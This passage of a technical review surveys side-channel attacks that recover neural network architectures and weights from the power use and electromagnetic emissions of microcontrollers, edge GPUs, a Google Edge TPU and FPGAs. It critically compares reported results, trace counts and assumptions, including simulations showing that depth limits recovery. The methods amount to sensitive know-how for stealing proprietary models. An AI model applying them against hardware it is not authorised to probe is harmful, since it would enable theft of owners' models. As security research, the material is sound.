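Later papers describe the 2019 results more cautiously. In a table comparing attacks, Coqueret and colleagues do not count the 2019 attack as a full extraction of weights and biases. Qaiss and colleagues, who include Batina, list it among the attacks that recovered "only a small number of weights", mostly from the early layers of small networks. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, which presents the experiments on both multilayer perceptrons as successfully recovering the networks' parameters. The two accounts would be compatible if the 2019 group had recovered only some of the weights from measurements and estimated how errors in the rest would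 affect accuracy, but neither paper states this.

The evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the whole attack. The 2019 study shows traces in which the neurons can be counted, timing profiles for the activation functions, and correlation curves for individual weights. For the complete networks, it reports mainly the final accuracies.

### The claim that effort grows linearly

Batina and colleagues state that the attack "scales linearly with the size of the network" and report no additional difficulties with the larger networks. They had already made the claim in *CSI Neural Network*, before reporting results on any network with more than 16 hidden neurons.

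The attack consists of many small, similar searches. Doubling the number of weights doubles the number of searches but doesn't make each one harder.

The group put the number of correlations at no more than

2 × N × n × 2ᵈ

where N is the number of layers, n is the number of neurons in the largest layer, and d is the number of bits the attacker tests for each weight. The 2 at the front comes from testing every neuron under two assumptions about its layer. They suggest using 16 bits instead of 32 to keep the search manageable, at the cost of some precision.

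The meaning of "size" here is not obvious. With 16 bits, the formula gives about 617 million correlations for the digit classifier if its 784 inputs count as the largest of six layers. Testing each of the 278,800 weights separately under both assumptions would take about 36.5 billion correlations. The formula seems to count one search for each input to a layer, which is enough if one search along the trace covers every neuron that uses that input. But the group had to realign the traces for each neuron, so they probably needed a separate search for each one.

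The distinction matters for wide networks because doubling the number of neurons in every layer doubles the formula's result but quadruples the number of weights between the layers. The digit classifier has about five times as many neurons as the side-channel network but about 46 times as many weights.

Recording also takes longer. The side-channel network took 9.8 milliseconds to run once. If running time is proportional to the number of weights, the digit classifier would take about 0.45 seconds, and each trace, averaged over ten runs, would take at least 4.5 seconds to record.

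The claim also assumes that recovering a weight in a deep layer takes no more traces than recovering one in the first layer. The 2019 experiments did not test this directly, and the later simulations by Qaiss and colleagues contradict it.

### The 2021 retrospective

*SCA Strikes Back* repeats the linear-scaling claim and the results for the side-channel network and the image network. It leaves out the digit classifier, the largest of the three, without giving a reason. The article is much shorter than the original paper, so there may not have been room.

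Batina and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, "but also a realistic demonstration". They acknowledge that they had validated the attack only on microcontrollers, but maintain that it also applies to graphics processors and reconfigurable chips.

### Replications on microcontrollers

*BlackJack* (2023) comes closest to replicating the combined attack. It proposes defending small connected devices by shuffling the order of operations, and it tests this defence against a reproduction of the 2019 attack, chosen as representative of power and electromagnetic attacks. The reproduction covers the same steps, from timing the activation functions to finding the weights and layer boundaries. For the attack's success on unprotected networks, the paper cites the original finding that the copies lose less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. When the target used the shuffling defence, the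 recovered weights produced a much less accurate network.

Other studies on microcontrollers recover the weights of complete networks, but they start from a known architecture:

| Study | Architecture | Weights | Biases | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Recovered | Reported as recovered | Not mentioned | Three trained networks |
| Maji and colleagues | Known | All recovered | All recovered | Two-layer digit classifier |
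| Joud and colleagues | Known | All 64 recovered | None in the network | Five hidden layers with made-up weights |
| Coqueret and colleagues | Known | Recovered except in the last layer, assuming perfect readings | Recovered together with the weights | Up to 1.7 million parameters |

Méndez Real and Salvador make the same distinction between the first two studies in their survey. They class the 2019 attack as needing minimal knowledge of the network, and the attack by Maji's group as needing knowledge of its architecture.

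Working on the Cortex-M7, Joud's group have come close to repeating both halves of the 2019 attack. In 2022 they recovered weights from floating-point networks running their own code, and in 2023 they recovered architectures from quantised networks running CMSIS-NN. They have not yet recovered both from the same network.

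## Do these attacks work on edge GPUs and AI accelerators?

The microcontrollers in these attacks perform one multiplication at a time. Larger networks usually run on hardware that performs dozens or thousands at once, such as GPUs and accelerators (chips built for neural network arithmetic). Researchers also build accelerators on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

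Attacks on edge GPUs and AI accelerators have recovered the architectures of large, widely used networks. Weight recovery is less advanced because it depends on isolating a much smaller signal.

### How other multiplications bury a weight

An attacker who measures a parallel chip records the combined emissions of all the units working at that moment. In a toy example without noise, two units multiply the same input by secret weights, the first by 3 and the second by 5. For inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the first unit's products contain two, two, four and three 1 bits, and the second unit's contain two, four, three and three. The attacker therefore measures totals of 4, 6, 7 and 6.

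| Candidate weight | Correlation when only the second unit works | Correlation when both units work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1, 2 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 or 6 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The second unit's weight of 5 matches the measurements best when that unit works alone, but when both units work at once, 5 matches no better than 1, 2 or 4, which neither unit uses. More inputs would probably distinguish 5 from the other values, but every additional unit adds another unknown signal to the total.

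Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, examined how quickly the problem grows. They simulated an accelerator in which all units receive the same input, multiply it by their own 8-bit weights and add the products to their own running totals. The simulation had no measurement noise, so the only interference came from the other units:

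SNR = variance of the target unit's signal / variance of the other units' combined signal

If 15 units had independent and equally variable signals, this ratio would be 1/14, or about 0.07. The true ratio is lower because the units share an input, so their signals tend to rise and fall together. On average, the attack needed a ratio of at least 0.045, and it failed at about 15 units, beyond which some wrong candidate matched the total better than the correct weight.

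The correct weight's correlation does not fall to zero. For the eighth multiplication in each unit, it roughly follows

ρ(n) = 0.482 × e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

where n is the number of units. This gives about 0.46 for four units and 0.40 for eight, and then hardly changes. (The curve fits badly at the start. It gives 0.68 for a single unit, where the simulated correlation is 1.) The attack fails because wrong candidates also correlate well with the total. Recording more traces doesn't solve this, because averaging can't remove interference that depends on the same inputs as the signal.

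Brosch and colleagues then built the design on an FPGA and measured its power consumption. With one unit, the attack succeeded with about 20,000 traces, although the correct candidate's correlation of 0.79 was barely above the best wrong candidate's 0.77. With about eight units, the attack failed even with 100,000 traces. Weights from a trained digit classifier gave similar results. The FPGA ran at 1 MHz, hundreds of times slower than an edge GPU, which made the measurements easier.

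These limits apply to measurements of the whole chip. A small probe close to the surface can pick up some units more strongly than others, and the group conclude that attackers need localised electromagnetic measurements for more parallel chips, though they did not test any. The limits also depend on how the chip divides the work. In this design, the units share an input but have different weights. In designs where the units have different inputs, their signals are independent, and recording more traces does help.

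### Reading the layers of a network on a GPU

A GPU performs the multiplications within a layer in parallel, but it still has to finish one layer before starting the next. In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) used this to study small image networks running in PyTorch on Linux on a Jetson Nano, which has a 128-core GPU. Interruptions from other processes shifted parts of the traces, but each convolutional layer, pooling step and fully connected layer (the kind that makes up a multilayer perceptron) was still visible as a separate burst of activity. When the researchers increased the number of fully connected layers from four to six, the extra bursts appeared on the trace.

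The researchers estimated the number of neurons in a layer from how long the layer took to run. The GPU calculates many neurons together, so individual neurons cannot be counted by eye as on a microcontroller. Timing works only if the layer is too large for the GPU to process at once. A chip that performs 128 multiplications at a time needs one round for up to 128 multiplications, but two for 129. In the experiments, the duration increased roughly in proportion to the layer's size from 30 to 100 neurons. Even after averaging 50 measurements for each size, the researchers could not reliably detect a difference of one neuron, so the method gives only an approximate count.

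The duration of the activation function was more informative. These times, in microseconds, are for applying each function to the 4,704 outputs of the first convolutional layer:

| Activation function | Shortest | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33 | 33.5 | 34 |
| Tanh | 34 | 36.0 | 37 |
| Sigmoid | 41 | 43.3 | 46 |
| Softmax | 123 | 124.5 | 127 |

The sigmoid took about 32 times as long as ReLU on average on the 8-bit microcontroller, but only 1.3 times as long on the GPU. However, each function's duration on the GPU varied so little that the only ambiguous time is 34 microseconds, which could mean either ReLU or tanh. The attacker needs to know how many values the function processes, since this also affects the duration, but does not need to know the inputs.

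### Recognising a known design

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) attacked much larger networks on the same board. They considered 15 published image networks with 2.5 million to 43.3 million parameters, including several versions each of MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet. The attacker knows that the target is one of these 15 and has to find out which.

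Some of the models are easier to tell apart by timing, and others by signal shape. The three DenseNets produce similar patterns, but their durations differ clearly. NASNetMobile takes about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal repeatedly drops close to zero.

The group automated the comparison by training a small neural network on traces from five copies of each design. They tested it on 900 traces from three further copies of each, all with different random weights. The network identified the right design from a single trace 99 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. The group made the task easier by slowing the GPU to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum speed, and by using the same board for training and testing.

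This kind of attack can only identify architectures that the attacker has already recorded. If the device ran a network other than the 15 the classifier covers, the classifier would still pick one of those 15. The attack remains useful because many developers use a published architecture instead of designing their own, and a correct match gives the attacker every detail of that architecture.

### Recovering a design from scratch

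To recover a network's architecture, an attacker has to determine each layer's type and settings. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this in *TPUXtract* for networks running on the Google Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose internal design is secret. They list 5,528 possible configurations for a layer, so two layers have about 31 million combinations. Recording examples of every combination in advance would be impractical for a deep network.

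The researchers also could not analyse each layer separately, because a layer's trace depends on the layers before it. For example, a pooling layer has four times as much data to process when it follows a convolutional layer with 32 filters (grids of weights) as when it follows one with 8. They therefore worked from the first layer onwards. At each step, the attacker runs a series of test networks on the device, each made up of the layers recovered so far plus one possible configuration of the next layer. The attacker compares a single trace of each test network with the target's trace and keeps the configuration that correlates best. The work then grows in proportion to the number of layers.

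The group tested 18 networks with between 28 and 242 layers and recovered 99.91 percent of the settings on average. The errors were small. In MobileNet V2, which has 308 settings, the only mistake was counting 963 neurons in a layer that has 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the deepest network would take about a month.

The published list of possible configurations includes filter sizes from 2 to 7, but MobileNets rely heavily on 1×1 filters, as Horváth and colleagues describe. The search must have covered options outside that list to produce these results, so the figures of 5,528 configurations and three hours per layer may be too low for these networks.

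The accuracy figure also leaves out how the layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The trace shows that these layers combine two inputs, but not where both inputs come from. For layers that add their inputs, the group could find the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and looking for a drop in the signal, but this requires an attacker who can alter the target network. The method did not work for layers that join their inputs end to end. In the accuracy tests, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker had guessed the connections correctly.

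The attacker must also be able to load test networks onto the device, but the attack recovers much more than earlier ones did. According to the group's comparison of the literature, the attack by Maia and colleagues on four desktop GPUs recovered the sequence of layers and the activation functions, but it recovered detailed settings only for convolutional layers.

*TPUXtract* does not recover weights. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) later tested a way to protect the weights on the same chip in *No TPU Left Behind*, but they evaluated it with a statistical leakage test and did not try to extract the weights. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an electromagnetic attack on the Edge TPU that recovers the network's inputs.

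### Structure and weights on programmable chips

Two studies of FPGAs tried to recover both the architecture and the parameters of binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. In *DeepEM* (2020), Yu, Ma and colleagues used electromagnetic traces to find the architecture but not the weights. Chmielewski and Weissbart explain that Yu's team estimated the weights by training a copy of the network on the target's answers to carefully chosen inputs.

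*DeepEM* combines a side channel with a query attack. Brosch and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The attacker needs the network's full numerical outputs, not just its labels, and the copy's accuracy differs from the original's because its parameters are only estimates.

Yli-Mäyry, Ito and colleagues (2021) used a method closer to the microcontroller approach in *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues list it among the attacks that extracted binary parameters from an FPGA through its electromagnetic emissions. Each binary weight has only two possible values, but the attacker still has to separate its signal from those of neighbouring weights.

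Attacks on 8-bit weights show how much this separation matters. Yoshida, Kubota and colleagues (2020) recovered weights from an accelerator with a 3×3 grid of units by measuring its power consumption. Nine units is slightly more than the practical limit Brosch and colleagues found, but these units process different inputs, so their signals are independent. Yoshida's group could reduce the interference by running several correlation analyses in sequence.

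Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a far more parallel commercial accelerator, whose maker encrypts its design. They recovered the sequence of layers from electromagnetic traces, and weights from the first two layers. But they could recover weights only in a simplified case, where each filter had one input channel and one output channel. (A colour image has three input channels, for red, green and blue.) With two channels, the accelerator processed too many weights at once for the attack to work easily.

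### Weights from edge GPUs

*BarraCUDA* was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. It works because a GPU cannot compute a neuron's whole sum in one step. Each parallel thread (a separate stream of calculation) builds up a running total, so an attacker can recover the weights in order, as on a microcontroller. The researchers predicted the signal from either the Hamming distance between successive totals or the Hamming weight of the new total, and both models worked.

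Horvath and colleagues targeted EfficientNet-B0, a real image network design with about 5.3 million parameters, but its weights were random rather than trained. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers on the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit floating-point weights. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit integers, they report extracting 316 parameters from the first layer.

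It is unclear how many of the 9,564 parameters the group recovered individually. They also describe the experiment as extracting one filter from the first two layers, and they show results for only a few weights. At their stated speed of six minutes per weight, extracting all 9,564 one at a time would take about 40 days, although an attacker can divide the work among many computers.

The upper limit of 20 million traces comes from the Jetson Nano, although *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* puts the number recorded at about 15 million. On the Orin Nano, a weight needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

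These attacks succeeded even though the GPUs ran far more than 15 threads. The first layer used 512 threads when the Orin Nano processed one image at a time and 7,232 when it processed 16 together. This 14-fold increase raised the number of traces needed to only about 500,000. The group explain that the GPU can't execute all these threads at once, so most of the additional ones wait, which lengthens the run without adding much noise.

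The group also recovered biases on the Jetson Nano. The original design has no biases in these layers, so the group added some to the first layer. Recovering one bias took about 5 million traces, and the biases leaked more clearly than the weights. On the Orin Nano, the software stored biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have too many possible values for the group to search.

The group also could not extract the network's second layer on the Orin Nano. Each running total there depends on four weights, and the attacker can't directly set a deeper layer's inputs to zero to isolate one of them. ReLU produces many zeros, so an attacker could record very many runs and keep only those in which the right inputs happen to be zero. An attacker could also calculate network inputs that produce the necessary zeros. The group tested neither method. They estimate that extracting the whole network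 would exceed their computing resources, but not those of a well-funded company or state.

### Using parallelism to strengthen the signal

*BarraCUDA* modelled the signal from a single thread and treated all the others as noise. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues noticed that many of the other threads use the same weight. A convolutional layer reuses its filters across the image, so the GPU may multiply one weight by many different inputs at once. An attacker who knows those inputs can use the other threads' emissions as additional evidence about the weight.

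GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. The target here was the GPU's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers and that modern networks rely on heavily. One such instruction produced 16 results that depended on the same weight, so the group predicted their combined signal:

P = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new contents of the memory slot that stores each result. This is the reverse of the case Brosch and colleagues studied, where the units shared an input and each additional unit added another unknown weight.

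The group tested the method on a network with two convolutional layers, running on a Jetson Orin Nano. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, which has 32 filters of nine weights each. They used chosen inputs, setting three out of every four to zero as in *BarraCUDA*.

*Kraken* gives two figures for the average number of traces its attack needs. It first states that the attack required "only 300 k traces on average", then that 100,000 were sufficient "in our attack", compared with millions in *BarraCUDA*. The average is more likely 100,000, because that figure clearly refers to *Kraken*'s own attack. The 300,000 figure may be a misplaced comparison, since it equals *BarraCUDA*'s average for 8-bit weights on the same board. If so, *Kraken*'s method reduced the average by a factor of three. The "millions" match *BarraCUDA*'s most difficult weights, not its average on this board.

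The reduction is still notable because the GPU ran at 920 MHz, up from 625 MHz in the earlier experiments, and Tensor Cores do more work in parallel. A further refinement combined signals from several moments in the same run, since the GPU uses each weight repeatedly. With three moments combined, recovering one of the weights took only about 10,000 traces.

### What an antenna can detect from a metre away

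In the second half of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues looked for information about weights in the far-field emissions of an RTX 4090, a large desktop GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model. In *Clairvoyance* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues had already used a GPU's far-field emissions to identify architectural features of image networks through obstacles.

The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token was easy to see as a separate burst on the trace. The bursts were also visibly longer when the GPU processed more texts together.

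The group then tested whether the emissions depended on the weights. With 300,000 traces, recordings with a fixed weight differed from those with random weights by more than the usual threshold for leakage. In one of these tests, the antenna was 25 cm from the chip with no glass in between, and the GPU processed 128 copies of the same input at once, which probably strengthened the signal.

This test can't give a weight's value. To look for one, the group moved the antenna to 100 cm, behind glass, and attacked one weight in each of three matrices (tables of weights) in the model's first layer. Each result on this GPU depends on eight weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven. This left 5,106 candidates. They recorded 2 million traces, consisting of 500 repetitions for each of 4,000 inputs, and ranked the candidates by correlation:

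| Matrix | Wrong candidates ranked above the correct weight |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

Random guessing would rank about 2,550 wrong candidates above the correct one on average, so the emissions clearly contained information about all three weights, but the attack identified only one.

For an attacker who doesn't know the other seven weights, the group describe a method that also guesses their combined contribution. This raises the number of candidates for each weight to as many as 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion. The method requires the attacker to hold that contribution constant while varying the remaining input. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't adjust the inputs individually. The group conclude that exploiting the far-field leakage is not yet practical.

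### Results and assumptions by target

| Study | Target | Channel | Recovered | Assumed known or available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Jetson Nano GPU | Timing and electromagnetic | Number of layers, approximate number of neurons, activation functions | Layer size, to identify the activation function |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano GPU, slowed down | Timing and electromagnetic | Which of 15 published designs was running | That the target was one of the 15 |
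| Kurian and colleagues, *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Electromagnetic | 99.91% of layer settings in 18 networks | Connections between layers, ability to run test networks |
| *DeepEM* | FPGA | Electromagnetic for architecture, outputs for weights | Architecture and estimated binary weights | Full numerical outputs |
| Yoshida and colleagues | FPGA with a 3×3 grid of units | Power | 8-bit weights | Inputs |
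| Gongye and colleagues | Commercial accelerator on an FPGA | Electromagnetic | Sequence of layers, some weights in the first two | Chosen inputs, single-channel filters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano GPU | Electromagnetic | 9,564 reported 16-bit parameters in two layers | Architecture, inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | Electromagnetic | 316 reported 8-bit parameters in one layer | Architecture, chosen inputs |
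| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | Electromagnetic | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | Architecture, chosen inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 GPU, 100 cm away through glass | Electromagnetic | One of three targeted weights | Architecture, inputs, seven neighbouring weights |

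## Can every layer of a deep, trained network be recovered?

Nobody has yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from a physical device. The obstacle might be the measurements, which better equipment could improve, or the networks themselves. To distinguish between these possibilities, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect measurements and found that correlation analysis has problems in deep networks even without noise.

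### An attacker with perfect measurements

Each simulated trace gives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the running totals inside the network. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and uses correlation analysis to recover the 16-bit floating-point weights in order. Errors are not corrected along the way, so one wrong weight can lead to errors in the weights recovered after it.

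The targets were trained networks that sort the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. For comparison, the group also simulated an attack on AES, the standard encryption cipher:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Original accuracy | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Counted as 1 | 16 key bytes | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 | 84.45% | About 5,000 |
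| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 92.78% | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, whereas the network figures are for the much easier task of making a copy about as accurate as the original. Even 150,000 traces were too few to copy the smallest network exactly.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are standard designs with similar numbers of weights, so the gap between their results suggests that depth matters more than size. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the next-to-last layer. That single attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

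All three networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values in each channel using four stored numbers. A real attacker would have to recover these numbers too, but the simulation did not include this.

### Rounding makes neighbouring weights indistinguishable

A 16-bit floating-point number has 10 mantissa bits, which is roughly three decimal digits. Suppose that a calculator keeps only three digits, and that an attacker has to decide whether a weight is 1.23 or 1.24. The input is 2, so the product is either 2.46 or 2.48. The calculator adds it to the running total:

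| Running total so far | New total if the weight is 1.23 | New total if the weight is 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.56 | 7.02 | 7.04 |
| 456 | 458 | 458 |

In the second case, the calculator stores the same number for both weights, so no measurement of the total can distinguish them. Joud and colleagues had suggested that the same effect makes biases hard to recover.

Multiplication can also erase the difference between two close weights. With an input of 1.3 and products rounded to three significant digits, weights of 2.01 and 2.02 give 2.61 and 2.63, but weights of 8.01 and 8.02 both give 10.4 because the larger products have only one digit left after the decimal point. In the simulation, weights with large mantissas were also more likely to share a product with their neighbours.

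Qaiss and colleagues measured how often the true weight and the next representable number led to the same stored total. This happened for about 25 percent of inputs for the first weight in a sum, about 50 percent for the second, and approaching 100 percent for weights late in a long sum.

Later weights are harder to recover because the running total tends to grow. Positive and negative products partly cancel, but the total still drifts away from zero, much like a random walk. After 1,000 products of similar size, it would typically be about 32 times as far from zero as a single product. Adding a new product to a total that large loses about five of the product's ten mantissa bits. In the small image network, each neuron in the first fully connected layer adds up 2,048 products.

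If measurements are free of noise, an attacker can tell two candidate weights apart using one input for which they predict different signals. If the predictions match on 25 percent of inputs, the chance that they match on all of ten independent inputs is about one in a million. If they match on 99.9 percent, the chance that they match on all of 1,000 independent inputs is 37 percent, and the attacker needs about 5,000 inputs to bring that chance below 1 percent.

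The leakage model makes matches more common, because two different totals can contain the same number of 1 bits. This problem is smaller with Hamming distance than with Hamming weight. For the small image network, the attack needed about 5,000 traces with Hamming distance and about 20,000 with Hamming weight.

In a neural network, a nearly correct weight predicts nearly the same signal as the correct one, so the two are hard to tell apart. AES avoids this problem because its designers made sure that a small change to the key scrambles the result. A nearly correct AES key therefore predicts the measurements no better than a random one.

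### Data vary less in deeper layers

Correlation analysis also needs inputs that vary. Suppose the first input to a neuron is always 0 or 1, and its weight is 3, or 11 in binary. The signal is then 0 or 2. A candidate weight of 7, or 111 in binary, predicts 0 or 3. Both candidates' predictions rise and fall with the signal, so both have a correlation of 1.00 with it. So does every other positive whole number, however many traces the attacker records.

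Deep layers come closer to this situation than early ones. A classifier has to give the same answer for very different photographs of a dog, so it gradually discards the differences between them. ReLU also sets many values to zero. A cipher, by contrast, is designed to produce output that looks random.

The attacker can limit the problem by choosing suitable inputs. Earlier studies mostly used random numbers, but in the simulation random images caused the most errors in nearly every layer, and their disadvantage grew with depth. Natural photographs worked much better, although those the network usually misclassified caused more errors from the fifth layer onwards. An attacker would therefore benefit from a large collection of images similar to those the network was designed for.

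A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so the attacker can also choose which position to analyze. The input may almost always be zero at some positions but vary a great deal at others. Qaiss and colleagues first used one fixed position for all traces, which failed on VGG-11 even with 40,000 traces. They then chose, for each weight, the position with the most distinct input values, and the copy matched the original's accuracy.

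### Why random weights are a misleading target

Some earlier experiments, including *BarraCUDA*, attacked networks with random rather than trained weights. To test whether this matters, Qaiss and colleagues gave the small image network two kinds of random weights and simulated 10,000 noise-free traces of each version.

The first version used weights spread evenly between −5 and 5, as in *BarraCUDA*. These are large for a trained network, and the values passing through the layers grew until they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. The second version used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library, and the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the deeper layers received inputs that barely varied, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. It got much further with the trained weights.

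Random weights can therefore make the deep layers look harder to attack than they are in a trained network, but they seem to have made the attack look easier on the first two layers of a network running on a noisy GPU.

### Signs that the attacker cannot see

Reversing a weight's sign barely changes the predicted signal when all the weight's inputs are zero or positive. In the small image network, this problem affects only the final layer, because batch normalisation follows ReLU in the other layers and produces negative values again. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, batch normalisation comes before ReLU, so the problem affects every layer after the first.

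Qaiss and colleagues corrected reversed signs by testing both versions of a neuron on the next layer. The wrong version gives that layer wrong inputs, so the correlations for the weights that depend on it are much lower.

No layer follows the final one, so its signs can't be checked by testing the next layer. Each neuron in the final layer scores one class, and a neuron with reversed signs makes the network consistently get that class wrong. This happened in the copies made from 6,000 and 7,000 traces, whose accuracy dropped sharply. A few labelled photographs of each class are enough to find the faulty neuron and correct its signs.

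### Why an approximate copy is much easier

The rounding that prevents exact recovery also makes small errors in the copied weights matter less. In the calculator example, a copy with a weight of 1.24 instead of 1.23 still gets a total of 458. When the possible values for a weight are hardest to tell apart, choosing the wrong one often has little effect.

Qaiss and colleagues found that convolutional layers and max pooling made wrong values more common, because each output depends on several inputs, any of which may be wrong. ReLU and batch normalisation, which process one value at a time, made wrong values less common.

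An exact copy may be impossible, but the missing weights may make no difference to the network's answers. In one of VGG-11's fully connected layers, some inputs were always zero, so their weights never affected the running total and the attack could not recover them. For the same reason, those weights never affected the network's answers. They could matter only if an unusual input to the network made one of those values non-zero.

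The group also used approximate copies of the small image network to make adversarial examples, changing each pixel by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. When the copy was built from enough traces, its examples fooled the original network about as often as examples made with an exact replica, and more often than examples made with a network trained independently on the same kind of data.

Qaiss and colleagues expect that an attacker could not correct early errors by waiting until later weights stop fitting the measurements and then going back. Small errors have little effect on a sum, so the later weights usually still fit.

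### How fast the effort grows with depth

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed to recover a layer grows exponentially with its depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

The number of traces needed cannot have kept doubling with each layer, because the eleventh layer would then have needed 320,000, and 20,000 were enough for the whole network. Difficulty did not rise steadily in the small image network either. As the number of traces increased, errors disappeared quickly from the third and fifth convolutional layers but slowly from the second and fourth, and the final layer was easier to recover than the one before it. The experiments show that depth makes the attack much harder, but three networks are too few to derive a formula for how much harder.

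This is still a serious problem for Batina and colleagues' 2019 claim of linear scaling. If deeper layers need more traces, the attacker has to record the extra traces, and each search takes longer. The 2019 networks had at most five layers of weights, fewer than any network in the simulation.

Horvath and colleagues similarly predicted in *BarraCUDA* that the number of traces "should not increase even if we attack more layers", reasoning that the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The simulation shows that the attack does need those inputs to vary enough to separate the candidates.

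A better method could lower the trace counts. The simulated attacker uses only one position of a filter for each weight and ignores the rest of the trace. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues combined the signals from several uses of the same weight and needed far fewer traces, although they attacked only a first layer. Coqueret and colleagues instead read which neurons are active, so the limits of correlation analysis do not directly apply to their method.

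### What partly recovered layers are worth

If the attack fails partway through the network, the attacker can tell roughly which layer it failed at. While the attack is working, the best candidate for a weight has a clearly higher correlation than the others. This gap shrinks sharply in the first layer where recovery fails.

The attacker can then keep the recovered layers and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues did this with all three networks, using up to 50,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer photographs they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made with these networks also fooled the original more often when more layers had been recovered.

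The test favoured the attacker because the photographs came from the same collection that the original network's owner would have used. A thief who wants a commercial network often lacks that data, which is part of the reason to steal the network, but such a thief also gains the most from needing less data. The recovered layers came from noise-free traces, so the experiment does not show how useful layers recovered from a real chip would be.

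### Adding noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the traces of the small image network. They express its strength as a standard deviation, in the same units as the number of 1 bits. Using one fixed position for each filter, they needed the following number of traces for a working copy:

| Noise | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 5,000 |
| 4 | About 200,000 |
| 8 | About 400,000 |
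| 16 | More than 800,000 |

They describe this growth as exponential too, but the table fits slower growth equally well, since doubling the noise from 4 to 8 only doubled the number of traces. In statistics, doubling the noise usually quadruples the number of measurements needed.

The noise on a real GPU is far greater. The group could not calculate it from the *BarraCUDA* data, so they simulated that experiment and adjusted the noise until the attack succeeded about as often as the original had, which gave a noise level of 850. At this level, the small image network would take more than 40 million traces if the requirement grew in proportion to the noise, and about 4.5 billion if it grew with the square of the noise. Both figures are rough extrapolations, but both exceed the maximum of 20 million traces that *BarraCUDA* used to recover any one weight.

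### Reassessing the GPU results

The reproduction of *BarraCUDA* used EfficientNet-B0 with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. As in the original experiment, the attacker received the true values of all earlier weights and inputs when attacking each new weight, so no mistake could affect the next step. Qaiss and colleagues then repeated the attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0, with images of the kind it was trained on and without supplying the true values:

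| Simulated attack with a noise level of 850 | Exact weights in the first layer | Exact weights in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and inputs, true earlier values supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights and suitable images, attacker's own earlier values | 33.9% | 1.74% |

The second attack changed the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors at the same time, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. But errors in the first layer can explain the collapse in the second. Each first-layer filter has 27 weights, so if only about a third of all the weights are exact, nearly every filter will contain several errors, and nearly every value the attacker calculates for the second layer may be wrong. This problem does not appear when the attacker is given the true values.

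A rough calculation shows why the first layer is already difficult. If a running total's 16 bits are random, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 2, so with noise of 850 the correct weight has a correlation of about 0.0024. With 12.24 million traces, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.0003, so the correct weight stands out clearly from unrelated candidates. But if a neighbouring weight's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the correct weight's, noise would put the neighbour ahead about 28 percent of the time, and each weight has several close neighbours.

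The *BarraCUDA* experiments still show that weights in both layers leak from a GPU. But a second-layer weight is much easier to recover when the attacker is given the true earlier values. According to Qaiss and colleagues, *Kraken* also assumes that the attacker knows the previous weights.

The new percentages count a weight as wrong even if only its last bit differs, so they do not show how many of the inexact first-layer weights were close enough to be useful. The noise level is an estimate, but a simulated attack on the small image network at the same level gave a similar result, with 38.3 percent of the first layer recovered exactly. The group also found that even much lower noise would prevent full recovery of EfficientNet-B0.

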